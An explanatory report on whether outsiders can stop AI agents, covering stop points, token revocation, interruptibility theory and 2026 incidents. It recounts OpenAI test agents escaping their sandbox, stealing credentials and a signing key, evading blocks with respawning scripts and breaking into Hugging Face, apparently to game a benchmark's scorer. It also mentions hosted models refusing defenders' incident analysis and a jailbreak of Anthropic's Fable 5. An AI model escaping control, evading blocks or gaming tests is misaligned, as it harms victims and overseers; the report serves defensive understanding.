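# Can a third party reliably stop an AI agent it did not build?

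## What has to be stopped, and who controls each part

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop so that it can use tools and take actions over many steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and move money. When an agent goes wrong, the organisation that runs it and sets its task (its operator) would normally switch it off. Stopping it is harder when the operator is asleep, does not care or cannot be found, and the one who wants it stopped is a third party, meaning anyone who neither built it nor runs it, such as a victim, a cloud company or a government. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that policymakers in the United States have proposed requiring "AI kill switches", and that some of the proposals would let officials order their use. An ordinary commercial agent has several switches rather than one, and different companies control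 them.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness runs the loop, turning the model's output into actions and feeding the results back in. The scaffold is further software that gives the model tools, memory and so on. This report calls the harness and scaffold together the driving program. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model asked to send an e-mail only produces a request, and the e-mail goes out only if the driving program, which has access to the mail account, executes that request. An outsider can therefore act on the program, by closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

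### One agent, five companies

Suppose an online furniture shop runs an agent that answers customers' e-mail and pays refunds. A model company trained the model, owns it, and serves it over the internet. A software company assembled the agent around the model and wrote the driving program, which runs on a server the shop rents from a cloud company. The agent reads and sends mail through an account at a mail company and pays refunds through an account at a payment company. The shop is the operator. The builder is two firms, the model company and the software company, and both may know little about what the shop does with the agent.

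One night the agent picks up the wrong address list and starts writing to a bicycle shop's customers to say their orders are cancelled. It also begins refunding furniture orders that nobody has complained about. The furniture shop's owner is on a plane. The bicycle shop's owner wants the agent stopped by breakfast but has no contract with any of the five companies. A stop point is a place where someone could interrupt the agent, and stop points differ a good deal in what they leave running.

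The model company can cut off the model by closing the shop's account or cancelling its key, which is called provider-side revocation. The loop then stalls at its next step, because the program's request for a plan returns an error. E-mails the program has already queued still go out. If the software company built in a fallback to a second supplier's model, the agent may resume within seconds. If the shop uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, there is no account to close and the maker cannot withdraw the model.

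Stop commands in the driving program, which looks like the natural place to stop an agent, don't guarantee that the work stops. The shop controls this program, sometimes together with the software company. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the documentation of seven frameworks and protocols for building agents. One of them, CrewAI, had no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and steps. Under A2A, a standard by which agents pass tasks to one another, the receiving side attempts a cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed". Under MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools, the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work". *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks and found that a cancel or a timeout did not reliably stop actions already under way.

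The cloud company can suspend the shop's account or switch off the machine without the shop's cooperation. Doing so stops the program and everything else on that machine, quite possibly including the shop's website. It does not stop a second copy that the shop runs with another host, or a batch of letters that the agent has already scheduled with the mail company for nine o'clock. Beyond the server, the only thing left to shut off is the building's electricity, which is the last step in one proposed six-step ladder of measures and would also stop other people's machines.

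The mail company and the payment company each control a credential, such as a password, key or token, that proves a right of access. Each company can revoke its own credential, which makes it invalid before it expires. The mail company can stop the letters this way but not the refunds, and the payment company can stop only the refunds.

The remaining option is network isolation, which means cutting the connections through which an agent reaches its targets or receives instructions. The cloud company can do this near the source. The bicycle shop can do it at the edge of its own network by refusing all traffic from the furniture shop, and this is usually the only stop point that a victim owns. Blocking there hardly helps in this case, because the letters go to the customers' inboxes, which belong to other mail companies. Where it does help, it protects only one target, and the agent keeps running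 against the others.

Perez similarly says that, in general, the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop only part of such a system.

People can also easily believe that a stop has worked when it has not. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which every report is true but the task has not fully stopped. Before the shutdown, the agent puts a message in a durable queue, and a provider makes a reservation on its behalf. The person in charge then receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the token that started the task, and sees the local process exit. But the message is still in the queue, and a worker program on another machine picks it up and turns the reservation into a real transaction.

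Zhu and Wang ran cases like this in a small test suite with no live providers. The late action still went through when they only cancelled the task or only retired the authority at its source. It was blocked when they also installed a fence, a rule at the receiving end that refuses anything resting on the old authority. The logic seems general enough to carry over to real services. If it does, a refusal by the payment company would do more to stop the furniture shop's refunds than anything the model company can do.

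Stopping the agent at any of these points cannot recall a letter it has already sent. Khan gives a delivered e-mail and a captured payment as examples of effects that a later rejection cannot undo, and this agent routinely sends e-mails and captures payments.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

Revoking a credential often doesn't take effect immediately. A program seldom logs in with a password every time. Instead, the mail company gives it two tokens, strings of characters that serve as proof of permission. The access token works for a limited time, and the mail service accepts it from whoever presents it, without checking with the system that issued it. When the access token expires, the program uses the refresh token to get a new one.

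Microsoft's access tokens last one hour by default. When one expires, the application automatically presents its refresh token, and Microsoft's identity service checks whether the user still has permission before issuing a new pair. Revocation mostly means cancelling the refresh token. The application then can't get new access tokens, but the one it already holds keeps working until it expires. An agent that sends a letter every two seconds could send up to 1,800 in that time.

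CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), a countermeasure sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, says that administrators cannot revoke access tokens for Microsoft 365 and must let them expire. That is probably a little too strong, since Microsoft describes a mechanism called continuous access evaluation that lets administrators revoke them in applications that support it. Many browser-based applications also issue their own session tokens after login, and only the application, not Microsoft, can revoke those directly.

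Most such tokens follow OAuth, a common standard for giving programs limited access to accounts. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) has the client, the program that obtained the token, request its revocation. For the furniture shop, the client is the agent's own driving program. The issuing server then invalidates the token. If it was a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens based on the same grant, if it can. The final draft, which Lodderstedt edited, allows for a delay during which the invalidation has reached only some servers.

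*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) is a draft standard that would let more parties request revocation. A security-incident tool or an outside identity provider could ask for all of a user's tokens to be revoked at once. The mail company presumably already has some arrangement with such parties, but not with the bicycle shop, which would still have to write to customer support.

### Four tests of a reliable stop

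A stop is reliable if it passes four tests. It has to come before the harm it is meant to prevent. It has to be complete, reaching every running copy of the agent and the work those copies have handed on. It has to last, so that the agent does not start again. And it has to be proportionate, so that it does not cause far more damage than it prevents.

Stopping wrong actions can also stop correct ones, and Zhan and colleagues measured this tradeoff in a smart-home service they built. A planning agent supplied a schedule, an assistant agent read it and switched a desk lamp on request, and a separate automation agent ran two other devices. The researchers corrupted the schedule and raised the alarm 15 seconds after the assistant had begun work. When they did nothing further, 13 more wrong lamp commands went through per run. When they rejected the faulty schedule at its source, 13 still went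 through, because the assistant had already read it. Blocking every device command stopped the wrong ones, but it also stopped all ten of the automation agent's correct commands.

Their own system, Airlock, records what each agent has read. In its finer setting, it withdrew only the assistant's permission to command devices, and it let through all ten good lamp commands and no wrong ones. It had little time to act, since the first preventable wrong command typically came 7.6 seconds after the alarm, and in the slowest 1% of cases an instruction to the busiest site took about 2.3 seconds or more.

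This result is encouraging for an operator. Every agent in the house ran inside one runtime, and the alarm identified the faulty schedule. Even so, when the team stress-tested the system with 63 agents, the records reached the coordinator so late that only 1 of 22 runs stayed free of wrong actions after the alarm. An outsider has no such records. The bicycle shop's owner cannot ask for one permission to be withdrawn without knowing that it exists, and will tend to ask for something more drastic, like switching off the server.

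How long a stop lasts gets less attention than how quickly it takes effect. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) separates revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and entitlements. After a revocation alone, a compromised agent may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other services, which could then be used again. The furniture shop faces a more ordinary version of the same risk if a clerk arrives at eight, finds the support agent down, and restarts it without having heard from anyone.

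### What an outsider has to find out first

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sort the possible switches into intervention levels, from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control needed to carry out a shutdown. An intervention owner need not have developed the technology or even own it. Each level allows both targeted and broad actions. For example, someone can block a single network address or disconnect many, and can shut down a single chip or a whole data centre.

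The right measures depend on the incident. Against a malicious person using a commercial model, CSET lists filtering addresses, restricting access to the model, blocking harnesses and disconnecting chips. Stopping an agent that has escaped its containment without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination among the people who control them.

They argue that before anyone can act, someone has to match information about the incident to a mechanism for stopping it. They say this may require finding out where the incident comes from, which mechanism or combination of mechanisms would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to evaluate the intervention and verify that it worked.

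At two in the morning, the bicycle shop's owner can answer almost none of this. The letters carry the furniture shop's name, so their origin looks clear, but nothing in them shows that an agent wrote them or which cloud it runs on. The least disruptive way to stop the letters is to revoke the agent's access to the mailbox. The mail company can do this, but a stranger probably has to ask through a web form. The owner can submit only a halt request, which has no legal force. A halt order, which is legally enforceable, has to come from a court or public authority.

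Verification may be the hardest part. If the letters stop, the agent may have stopped, or it may have reached the end of its list. Zhu and Wang's protocol handles this well by returning one of three verdicts: the old authority has no remaining path to a new action, it demonstrably has one, or nobody can tell. A timeout never changes the third verdict to the first. A service that offers no way to query it, fence it or get a final receipt from it can never support the first verdict, and none of the five companies offers the bicycle shop any of these.

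Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of deployment: those where one organisation governs every agent, those where several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation has what they call unilateral reach only where it governs every agent, and they advise it to work out in advance where that reach ends. The two shops are dealing with each other in an open environment, where neither has agreed to anything with the other.

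### The older theory of interruption

Researchers were studying how to stop AI agents well before commercial agents were common, but they first worried about what interruptions would teach the agent. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked whether an agent that learns from rewards would come to resist interruption or seek it. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Those trips earn nothing, which gives the robot an unintended reason to stay indoors.

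Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behaviour, rather than as another event in the world that it learns from. At each step the agent follows an interruption policy (such as "stop moving") with probability θ × I, and its ordinary policy otherwise. I depends on what has happened so far, including whether the operator has sent the stop signal. θ caps the probability of interruption. It can start low, so that the agent still explores enough to learn, and then rises towards 1. The ordinary policy is safely interruptible if, for any I and any interruption policy, there is a schedule for θ under which the agent still learns to act as it should if it were never going to be interrupted again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard learning method, has this property under the usual conditions, and that Sarsa, a close relative, has it after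 a simple modification.

All of this assumes that the person trying to interrupt the agent has a means of doing so. In the definition, θ and I are "part of the agent and not of the environment", and the aim is an agent that people can interrupt "just in the ways specified by the designers", explicitly not one that anyone can interrupt at any time. There are good reasons for that restriction. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

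The furniture shop's agent could be safely interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's sense, with no tendency to resist being stopped, and the bicycle shop's owner, who has a reason to stop it but no channel to it, would be no closer to doing so. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of interruptibility partway towards outsiders. It proposes standard mechanisms for trusted and authorised overseers to stop an agent, reliable tracking of the sub-processes the agent has delegated to other agents, and a safe way to resume if the stop was unwarranted. But these proposals are for a controlled marketplace that admits only agents with a registered identity and a known legal owner, whereas the bicycle shop's owner has only a web form at the mail company.

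## Hugging Face cuts off OpenAI's agents, July 2026

A victim that owns the machines under attack can do more with network isolation than the bicycle shop could. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts shared AI models and datasets, removed a large group of agents from its systems without knowing whose they were. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had built the agents and was running them, but it did not yet know that they had escaped.

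OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to see what the models could do. The agents got onto the internet through flaws in an internal software store and collected credentials that people had left exposed online. They used these credentials, together with flaws in how Hugging Face processes datasets, to break into Hugging Face's production systems.

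The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from that set. Hugging Face inferred that they had come for the test's answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) takes the slightly different view that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' records.

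METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that the agents had improvised inside the software store. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, which it attributed in its technical timeline to "an autonomous AI agent". METR's figures are approximate because the team had to leave most of the reading to AI models, and some of the models' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. But the difference between one agent and 700 matters to anyone trying to stop agents from outside. Hugging Face could see what was happening to its own systems but not how many agents were running, so it could never have checked that a stop had reached every copy.

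### What each company knew, and when

The two companies' accounts and METR's fit together as follows, with times in UTC.

| Date, 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Responders trace suspicious scanning to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | | After the agents' activity has knocked out the software store, OpenAI rebuilds it and then resumes its hacking tests |
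| 8 July | | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents read secrets from a production machine and later run commands on one | |
| 12 July | The attack slows down | Many agents stop at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | The security team cuts the agents' access | Agents steal the software store's signing key |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, attacker unknown | |
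| 17 July | | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | | An alert arrives at 12:03, and responders start stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Hugging Face says it has already replaced credentials that OpenAI has found | OpenAI recognises the agents as its own and blocks the test |
| 21 July | | OpenAI makes its role public |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shuts down the model family and finds one more copy on the last day |

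On 17 July, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face after reading about the break-in, as any customer might. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, dates this contact to 16 July.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July because it had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and wanted them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after an attacker stole them. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that the address of OpenAI's software store had turned up in its investigation. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the address, which may not have looked suspicious because OpenAI was a customer.

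Four days earlier, Hugging Face had written in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight. It therefore could not ask a model company to close anyone's account, and it knew of no operator to contact. It had reported the incident to law enforcement, but a halt order could not yet name anyone. Network isolation requires none of this information, which seems to matter more than any technical refinement when the victim must act quickly.

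### Getting the agents out

The agents' models and the programs driving them ran at OpenAI, not on Hugging Face's computers. The agents worked inside Hugging Face largely through a short script they had planted there. OpenAI reports that every five seconds the script fetched a file of commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, ran any new ones and uploaded the results. Hugging Face could delete the script and refuse further connections, but it could not switch off the agents.

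Hugging Face was slow to notice the intrusion. The agents first read secrets from a production machine early on Saturday 11 July. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so probably on Monday the 13th, through a system in which a language model sorts security alerts. Several security tools had picked up signs of trouble in the meantime, but nobody put them together in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an IT company's summary of the detailed account that Hugging Face published on 27 July.

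The security team cut the agents' network access on the Monday, and according to noze, the last recorded action was at 14:14 that day. Whether the agents could return depended on the other measures, which Hugging Face lists without saying when they were taken.

Hugging Face closed the entry path by fixing the two features of its dataset processing that had let a malicious dataset run code. The fix did not affect scripts already running or agents that already held a working key.

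Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines to remove the scripts. Deleting the scripts one by one might not have worked, because the agents had built what noze describes as a self-respawning fleet across eleven machines, so a deleted script could reappear.

Replacing credentials was probably the larger job. The agents had taken keys to Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code, internal chat and VPN, the private network through which staff reach internal systems. They had used the VPN key to enrol an outside machine, which could then reach systems closed to the public. They had also copied a signing key, which let them forge valid tokens. Cancelling individual tokens doesn't stop someone who can make new ones, so the signing key itself has to be replaced. Hugging Face says it revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

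Replacing the credentials also dealt with copies that Hugging Face couldn't reach. The agents had stored stolen credentials in an account at another company, where OpenAI found them on 20 July. At least two of those credentials no longer worked. As with Zhu and Wang's fence, it doesn't matter who still has a copy of a credential once the system has stopped accepting it.

The stricter admission rules limit which programs may run on Hugging Face's clusters, groups of machines that one system manages. The cluster checks each new program against these rules before starting it. The agents had used stolen rights to start a program that could access all the files on the underlying machine. A strict enough rule blocks such a program even if the request comes with valid credentials. Hugging Face did not publish the rules. According to noze, programs on the cluster can also no longer reach the service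 from which the agents had collected the machines' own credentials.

Finally, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, apparently in response to the weekend incident.

The measures took Hugging Face a lot of work and caused its users some disruption, for which it apologised. They hardly affected anyone else. A victim that isolates its own network therefore passes the test of proportionality much more easily than someone who switches off a server that other people use.

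### How much the cut-off achieved

The attack had slowed considerably by the time Hugging Face acted. noze reports 7,677 recovered actions on Saturday 11 July, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday up to the early afternoon. The main reason seems to be something that happened at OpenAI. At around 01:30 on Sunday, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but it suspects that an external process killed them, because so many stopped together and it had not seen agents discussing a time when their budgets would run out. It also thinks the agents became less interested because nothing they found at Hugging Face helped them fool the scorer.

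So an unexplained event, probably on OpenAI's own machines, may have slowed the attack as much as anything Hugging Face did. But Hugging Face still had to end the break-in, and nothing suggests that the remaining agents were about to leave. On Sunday afternoon they took database credentials and dozens of keys to outside services, and shortly before one o'clock on Monday morning they copied private source code through the VPN.

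The cut-off held. The transcripts that METR read support Hugging Face's statement that the agents lost access to its infrastructure on 13 July, and OpenAI also dates the compromise to 11–13 July. It is harder to judge how severely the cut-off was tested afterwards, because the agents most focused on Hugging Face had mostly stopped running.

METR describes the reasoning of three agents that had lost access. One noted that a token had expired, considered making a new one, and decided to wait. Another got an error, attributed it to an overloaded service, and decided to wait until the service recovered. The third told the others on the message board that its token was invalid and that this line of attack no longer worked. Three examples can't establish how 700 agents behaved, but two of the three would presumably have carried on if their access had come back. They had not taken the lockout as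 an instruction to stop, so Hugging Face had to keep them out for as long as they ran.

Partial blocks had failed before. On 10 July, Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, and the agents began looking for ways around this, such as going through a machine elsewhere. Hugging Face's timeline, in extracts reposted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes agents that changed channels when the company blocked one and rebuilt their tools each time a short-lived test environment started from scratch. The measures had to overlap, because closing the entry path on Saturday and replacing the keys on Wednesday would probably have been useless against agents like these.

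The stop came too late to keep the agents from downloading four private code repositories and reading five datasets connected with hacking tests, and new credentials do not undo that. The damage could have been far worse. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, as saying that the agent made every destructive call to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the action. Hugging Face avoided worse damage because of the goal the agents happened to have. They were inside for more than two days, which would have given agents with a destructive goal time to delete data.

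### The machine in the middle

The agents worked through an application hosted on Modal, a third company that rents out computing power. One of Modal's customers had put the application online, and it ran code for anyone who sent it, with no login. The agents took it over on 9 July and used it as their base. Modal says in *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* that its platform was not compromised and that the agents' code stayed inside that one customer's container. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told reporters the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

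Cutting off Hugging Face's own network did not affect this machine, which the agents could still have used to attack somebody else. How Hugging Face dealt with the machine is the least clear part of the case. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which Hugging Face says it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the machine "during our counter-intervention to stop the intrusion". The passage does not explain what the counter-intervention was.

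According to METR, Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July to get the agents locked out of the Modal customer's application. If that was all Hugging Face did, it stopped the agents by asking a cloud company to halt them, and it was not the company's customer for the machine involved. The request apparently worked, although Modal does not say in its note who ended the agents' access or whether it used its power to suspend a customer.

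Hugging Face's staff may have got the logs from Modal or its customer. But the application ran code for anybody, so they could also have gone in the way the agents did and copied the logs themselves. Neither the passage that Schneier reproduces nor Modal's note shows which happened or who, if anyone, authorised it.

Whether a defender had permission to enter the customer's machine matters legally. Schneier asks why OpenAI is not facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers. A defender who entered without permission would have to worry about the same law, however good the reason. If the customer or Modal gave permission, that legal risk disappears, and the case is an encouraging example of two companies, and perhaps a third, cooperating within a day. The public evidence fits entry with permission at least as well as entry without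 it, but doesn't prove there was permission.

The incident also affected bystanders other than Modal's customer. OpenAI said on 28 July that it involved four accounts on four services. One was at a company that stores software packages for its users, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". From 9 to 13 July the agents used a leaked credential to keep tools and stolen data in a user's account there. OpenAI found no sign that they got any further into Organization 1's systems. OpenAI started to preserve and remove the publicly accessible files after the alert on 19 July, so the files seem to have stayed up for about a week after the agents lost access to Hugging Face.

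JFrog makes Artifactory, the software repository whose flaws let the agents out, but OpenAI ran its own copy, so JFrog could not switch it off and could only repair the product. OpenAI reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July, and within days the agents were exploiting others. JFrog has since fixed the product. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to Artifactory release notes that list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. A repair like this protects other users from the same attack, including by humans, but it doesn't stop an agent that is already out and no longer needs the flaw.

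### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face had to find out which credentials the agents had stolen before it could replace them, which was difficult because the agents had split up and encrypted their data. According to noze, a plain search of the logs turned up only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face found once it had worked out the encryption. A victim that replaced only the credentials found by the plain search could have left most of the stolen ones working.

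Hugging Face used AI models for the analysis, starting with hosted models, which run on their providers' servers. Forlini identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused a large part of the work. The analysis required submitting thousands of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines. It says the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

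METR's team had a similar problem at OpenAI. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, but the model's safeguards interfered with this work at first, and OpenAI had to provide a version without the hacking filters. METR calls this access crucial for its work. Hugging Face had no such arrangement with a model company during its emergency.

Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost to the refusals. Some of the logs came from the machine at Modal, so much of the analysis probably followed the network cut. In that case, the refusals delayed the replacement of credentials and the account of what happened, but not the expulsion itself. Open-weight models are hard to stop because anyone can run them, and the defenders benefited from that here. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, but it advises other defenders to have a capable model they can run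 themselves and to test it before they need it.

### Agents still running at OpenAI

Hugging Face had ended the agents' access to Hugging Face. OpenAI's test went on for another six days.

On Sunday 19 July, agents in the same test environment took control of the machine that ran their software store, then moved through OpenAI's research systems. They read 956 secrets from a credential store, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring, and gained administrator rights over a cluster. OpenAI is the only source for this, because its agreement with METR limited METR's investigation to events up to 13 July. There is little reason to doubt the account, since it embarrasses OpenAI.

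These may have been different agents from the ones Hugging Face had shut out. In one of the runs that day the agents used a different internal model, and the coordinators of the earlier attack had stopped a week before. Earlier agents had left a stolen signing key, and code for forging tokens with it, in the software store. The new agents found both and used them to make themselves administrators. Even a complete list of running agents would not have shown the key or the code. Stopping the activity for good required stopping the test, cleaning out the store and replacing the key, and only OpenAI could do any of these.

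OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Investigators traced it to an ExploitGym run and understood that the agents were using the software store both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Some hacking is expected in a test of hacking ability, so the staff may well have thought the test was working as intended.

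A week later the agents' traffic brought the software store down. This time responders found planted plug-ins and an unauthorised user account that amounted to full control of the store. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement, which wiped the messages. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp that the message board existed or what it meant, although its responders had described the board on 27 June. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and a few minutes after midnight the agents were back on the internet.

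The people with the most control over the system rebuilt it, which stopped the models for about two days. The rebuild removed the flaw the models had found and the messages they had left. The same kinds of model then went back to the same test, with many of the same unsolvable tasks, and found another flaw and another way to leave messages.

OpenAI moved faster once it took the problem seriously, but still more slowly than the agents. It took the first steps to stop the test five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. Three minutes earlier, an agent had solved its assigned hacking task in the intended way. Overnight, responders shut down six programs that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 sections of the software store that the agents had used for messages. On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, at first denied its research workloads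 any outbound network access, and removed the software store from the environment.

Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack had stopped and that the model files were locked away. But OpenAI says all training and use of the main model ended on 25 July, which suggests that the earlier report was incomplete or covered something narrower. On 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family that had been running with little traffic. This was 32 days after the advice of 27 June, even though OpenAI owned the model, the program driving it and the test.

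Part of the explanation is that OpenAI seems to have had no single switch for halting tests. The improvements it announced include tools that let responders find and halt every test of a given kind across the company. It has also told its teams to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, and it is working on a system that would end a test automatically when nobody answers the alert. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it made that estimate in hindsight and about its own product, and the alert of 27 June shows that a warning does not always get a test stopped.

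The same doubt applies to what Hugging Face might have achieved by writing to OpenAI. If Hugging Face had recognised the address of the software store on 13 July and sent a halt request that day, OpenAI would have had evidence of a break-in at another company, which its staff did not have in June. Judging by what happened on 19 July, OpenAI could then have begun stopping the test within hours, nearly a week earlier than it did. But it would have had to believe the request and find someone on duty who knew which test the request was about.

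## Anthropic withdraws two models on a government order, June 2026

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, withdrew two models from every customer worldwide within about five hours of a US government order. This happened a month before OpenAI had to search for its own runaway tests. Officials wanted to keep the models from people they thought should not have them, rather than to stop a particular agent, but every agent that relied on either model lost access to it that same evening. The episode shows how the broadest kind of provider-side revocation affects running agents.

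### From one key to a whole model

The narrowest action a model company can take is to cancel a single key, the string of characters a program sends with each request to identify the customer. If the customer gives each of its programs a separate key, only one program loses access.

In principle the provider can see a lot of what an agent does with a key. The model doesn't remember earlier requests, so the driving program keeps sending it a record of the task, including the results of earlier actions, and the model sends back the next action. All of this passes through the provider's computers, whereas a victim sees only the actions that reach its own systems. But the provider can review the record later only if it keeps it, and some business customers insist that it keep nothing. On Copilot, a coding assistant, every Claude model except Fable 5 ran on those terms, according to GitHub (2026).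 For Fable 5, Anthropic kept prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to run software that detects abuse. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), a trade article, adds that this applied on every platform that served the model, because Anthropic wanted to look for abuse across many requests rather than one at a time.

Closing an account cancels all its keys. This makes sense when a customer runs several harmful agents or would replace a cancelled key with a new one. But if the software company that assembled the furniture shop's agent holds the account with the model company, closing it also stops the agents of every other shop that the software company supplies. The model company might have no way to tell the shops apart.

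A provider can also restrict a class of users, such as everyone in one country. Anthropic already prohibits access from China (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). To enforce such a restriction, the provider has to know the relevant fact about every user, such as their location or nationality. An internet address gives a rough location but not a nationality.

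Withdrawing the model altogether requires no information about users, which is how Anthropic ended up doing it.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells its models, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

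According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. Washington time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified "national security threat". This seems to have been only a halt request, and Anthropic let the deadline pass. The halt order arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline.

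The order put the models under export control, which normally restricts what may be sent abroad, but did not require Anthropic to switch them off. US law also recognises a "deemed export", which happens when a company lets a foreigner in the US use something under export control, as Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains. Anthropic therefore needed licences for customers abroad, foreigners among its American customers and its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, announced that the company was disabling both models for everyone. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

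Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m., according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Axios reports that users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. That is three and a half to five hours after the order, and roughly a day after Amazon's first call. By comparison, OpenAI took ten days in July to reach the last running copy of its research models after its alert. A commercial model is probably easier to withdraw because its name is widely recognised and customers reach it through a few well-known access points.

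### The case for the order and the case against it

The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, as Perez notes, so the available explanations come from officials' statements. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, meaning a way around the model's safeguards. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. Other officials complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that they also claimed the company had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

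A more serious reason for the order would be that someone was already using the jailbreak. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of doing so. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

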